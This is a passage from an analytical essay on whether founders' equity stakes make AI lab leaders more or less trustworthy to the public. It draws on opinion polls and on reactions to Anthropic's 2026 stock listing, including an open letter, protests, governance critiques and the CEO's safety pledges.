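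A known stake can even make someone more believable when he argues against his own interest. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) gave students statements attributed to a convicted criminal. He persuaded few of them when he argued for weaker courts, but many when he argued for stronger ones. By the same reasoning, a founder with billions in shares should sound more convincing than Altman when calling for a slowdown, because the founder appears to have more to lose. This helps Amodei only if listeners think a slowdown would cost him money, but commentators such as Thompson suspect a slowdown would help the leading labs.

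### What opinion polls have asked

Americans' trust in AI companies was low well before the events of 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, about six in ten had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew separately surveyed about 1,000 AI experts, and 55% of them also had little or no confidence, so the public's doubts cannot come only from unfamiliarity with the technology.

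Gallup and Bentley University surveyed just over 3,000 US adults in May 2025, and 31% said they trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, up from 21% two years earlier. The question was about businesses in general, most of which only buy AI, so it is a weaker guide to opinion about the labs.

Another Pew poll asked 5,086 adults in January and February 2025 for their opinions of two lab owners, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Zuckerberg was viewed unfavourably by 67% and favourably by 25%, and Musk by 54% and 42%. Both men own large parts of their companies, and Americans have known for years that they are very rich. But the poll was taken shortly after Musk joined the Trump administration, and most Republicans liked him while most Democrats did not, so the results reflect politics more than shareholdings. The poll also measured whether people liked the two men, not whether they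 trusted them with a dangerous technology.

None of these questions mentioned what the leaders owned, so the answers cannot show whether equity raises or lowers trust. A pollster could test this by describing a fictional lab head, telling a random half of respondents that she owns 2% of the lab and the other half that she owns none of it, and asking whether they would believe her if she said a model was safe. In a third version, she could have no stake in the lab but a large one in its electricity supplier, which is closer to Altman's position.

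### The reaction to Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 made its founders' stakes public. Newspapers reported each founder's fortune, but most of the organised criticism was about something other than the founders' wealth.

The day before trading began, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, an open letter that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl signed it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. So did Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible and seldom agrees with safety researchers.

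The signatories' main charge was that Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, Anthropic had told investors that each version of Claude helped build the next, and called this a "virtuous cycle". The center also objected that the company had dropped its promise to pause and had lobbied to weaken AI bills in California and New York. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) noted that the letter criticized Anthropic's conduct and was not a technical test of its models.

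The letter accused Anthropic of trying to amass power "in the name of greater good". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said the signatories all saw the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". A founder who gives away his shares will not reassure people who think this, since they worry about leaders who believe in their own good intentions, and the 80% pledge might even strengthen that worry.

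More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety. Asked about the offering, he said, "It literally doesn't matter whether they invest. We have to stop RSI" (recursive self-improvement), according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*. Speakers wanted a ban on recursively self-improving systems. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reported that protesters also complained that AI companies were getting rich while being reckless.

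Wealth was a much larger part of the protest outside the Nasdaq in New York. Hendrix (2026) reported in *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* that climate campaigners, socialists and community groups held signs reading "Stop Tech Oligarchs". Wilkins (2026) reported in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* that the organisers argued insiders could cash out, leaving the pension funds of teachers and firefighters to bear the losses if the AI boom ended. Early and late investors do differ in this way, but the founders kept nearly all their shares. If the price collapsed, they would lose far more than any pension saver, though they would still be rich.

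Legal scholars and columnists were more concerned with control. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) argued that ordinary shareholders would need faith that the seven founders would always do the right thing, because shareholders would have "zero voice". This is slightly too strong, since Class A votes decide a matter when the founders cannot agree, but shareholders cannot defeat the founders when they do agree. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, made a similar point about the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust together, saying that people can only decide whether to trust them to give society's interests proper weight (Tangermann, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, 2026).

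The trust is supposed to reduce the need for such faith, but the founders may be able to dissolve it. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), this would take approval from all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could "ally against the trustee" in a dispute over a safety decision. This supports Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. However, any one founder could block the dissolution, which is some protection if the seven disagree.

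On the day of the listing, Amodei responded to doubts about money by promising that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. He wrote that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He told CNBC that the company could drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose 90, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, feared that being listed could push Anthropic to develop AI more aggressively to protect its competitive advantage.

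Some former allies had stopped listening to such promises by then. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Fortune that many researchers he knew believed Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed" (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to create a "race to the top on safety" and remained true to that vision. Adler's account is second-hand, and no poll has shown how common the view is among researchers, but the people he described follow the company closely and once tended to support it.

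Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that the real test of a public-benefit promise comes when the benefit "becomes costly", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is an early sign that he meant what he wrote, but the shares rose that morning, so keeping the promise did not visibly cost him anything. A delay that made the shares fall would be stronger evidence. Anyone could then estimate each founder's loss from their published stakes, whereas nobody could do the same for Altman.
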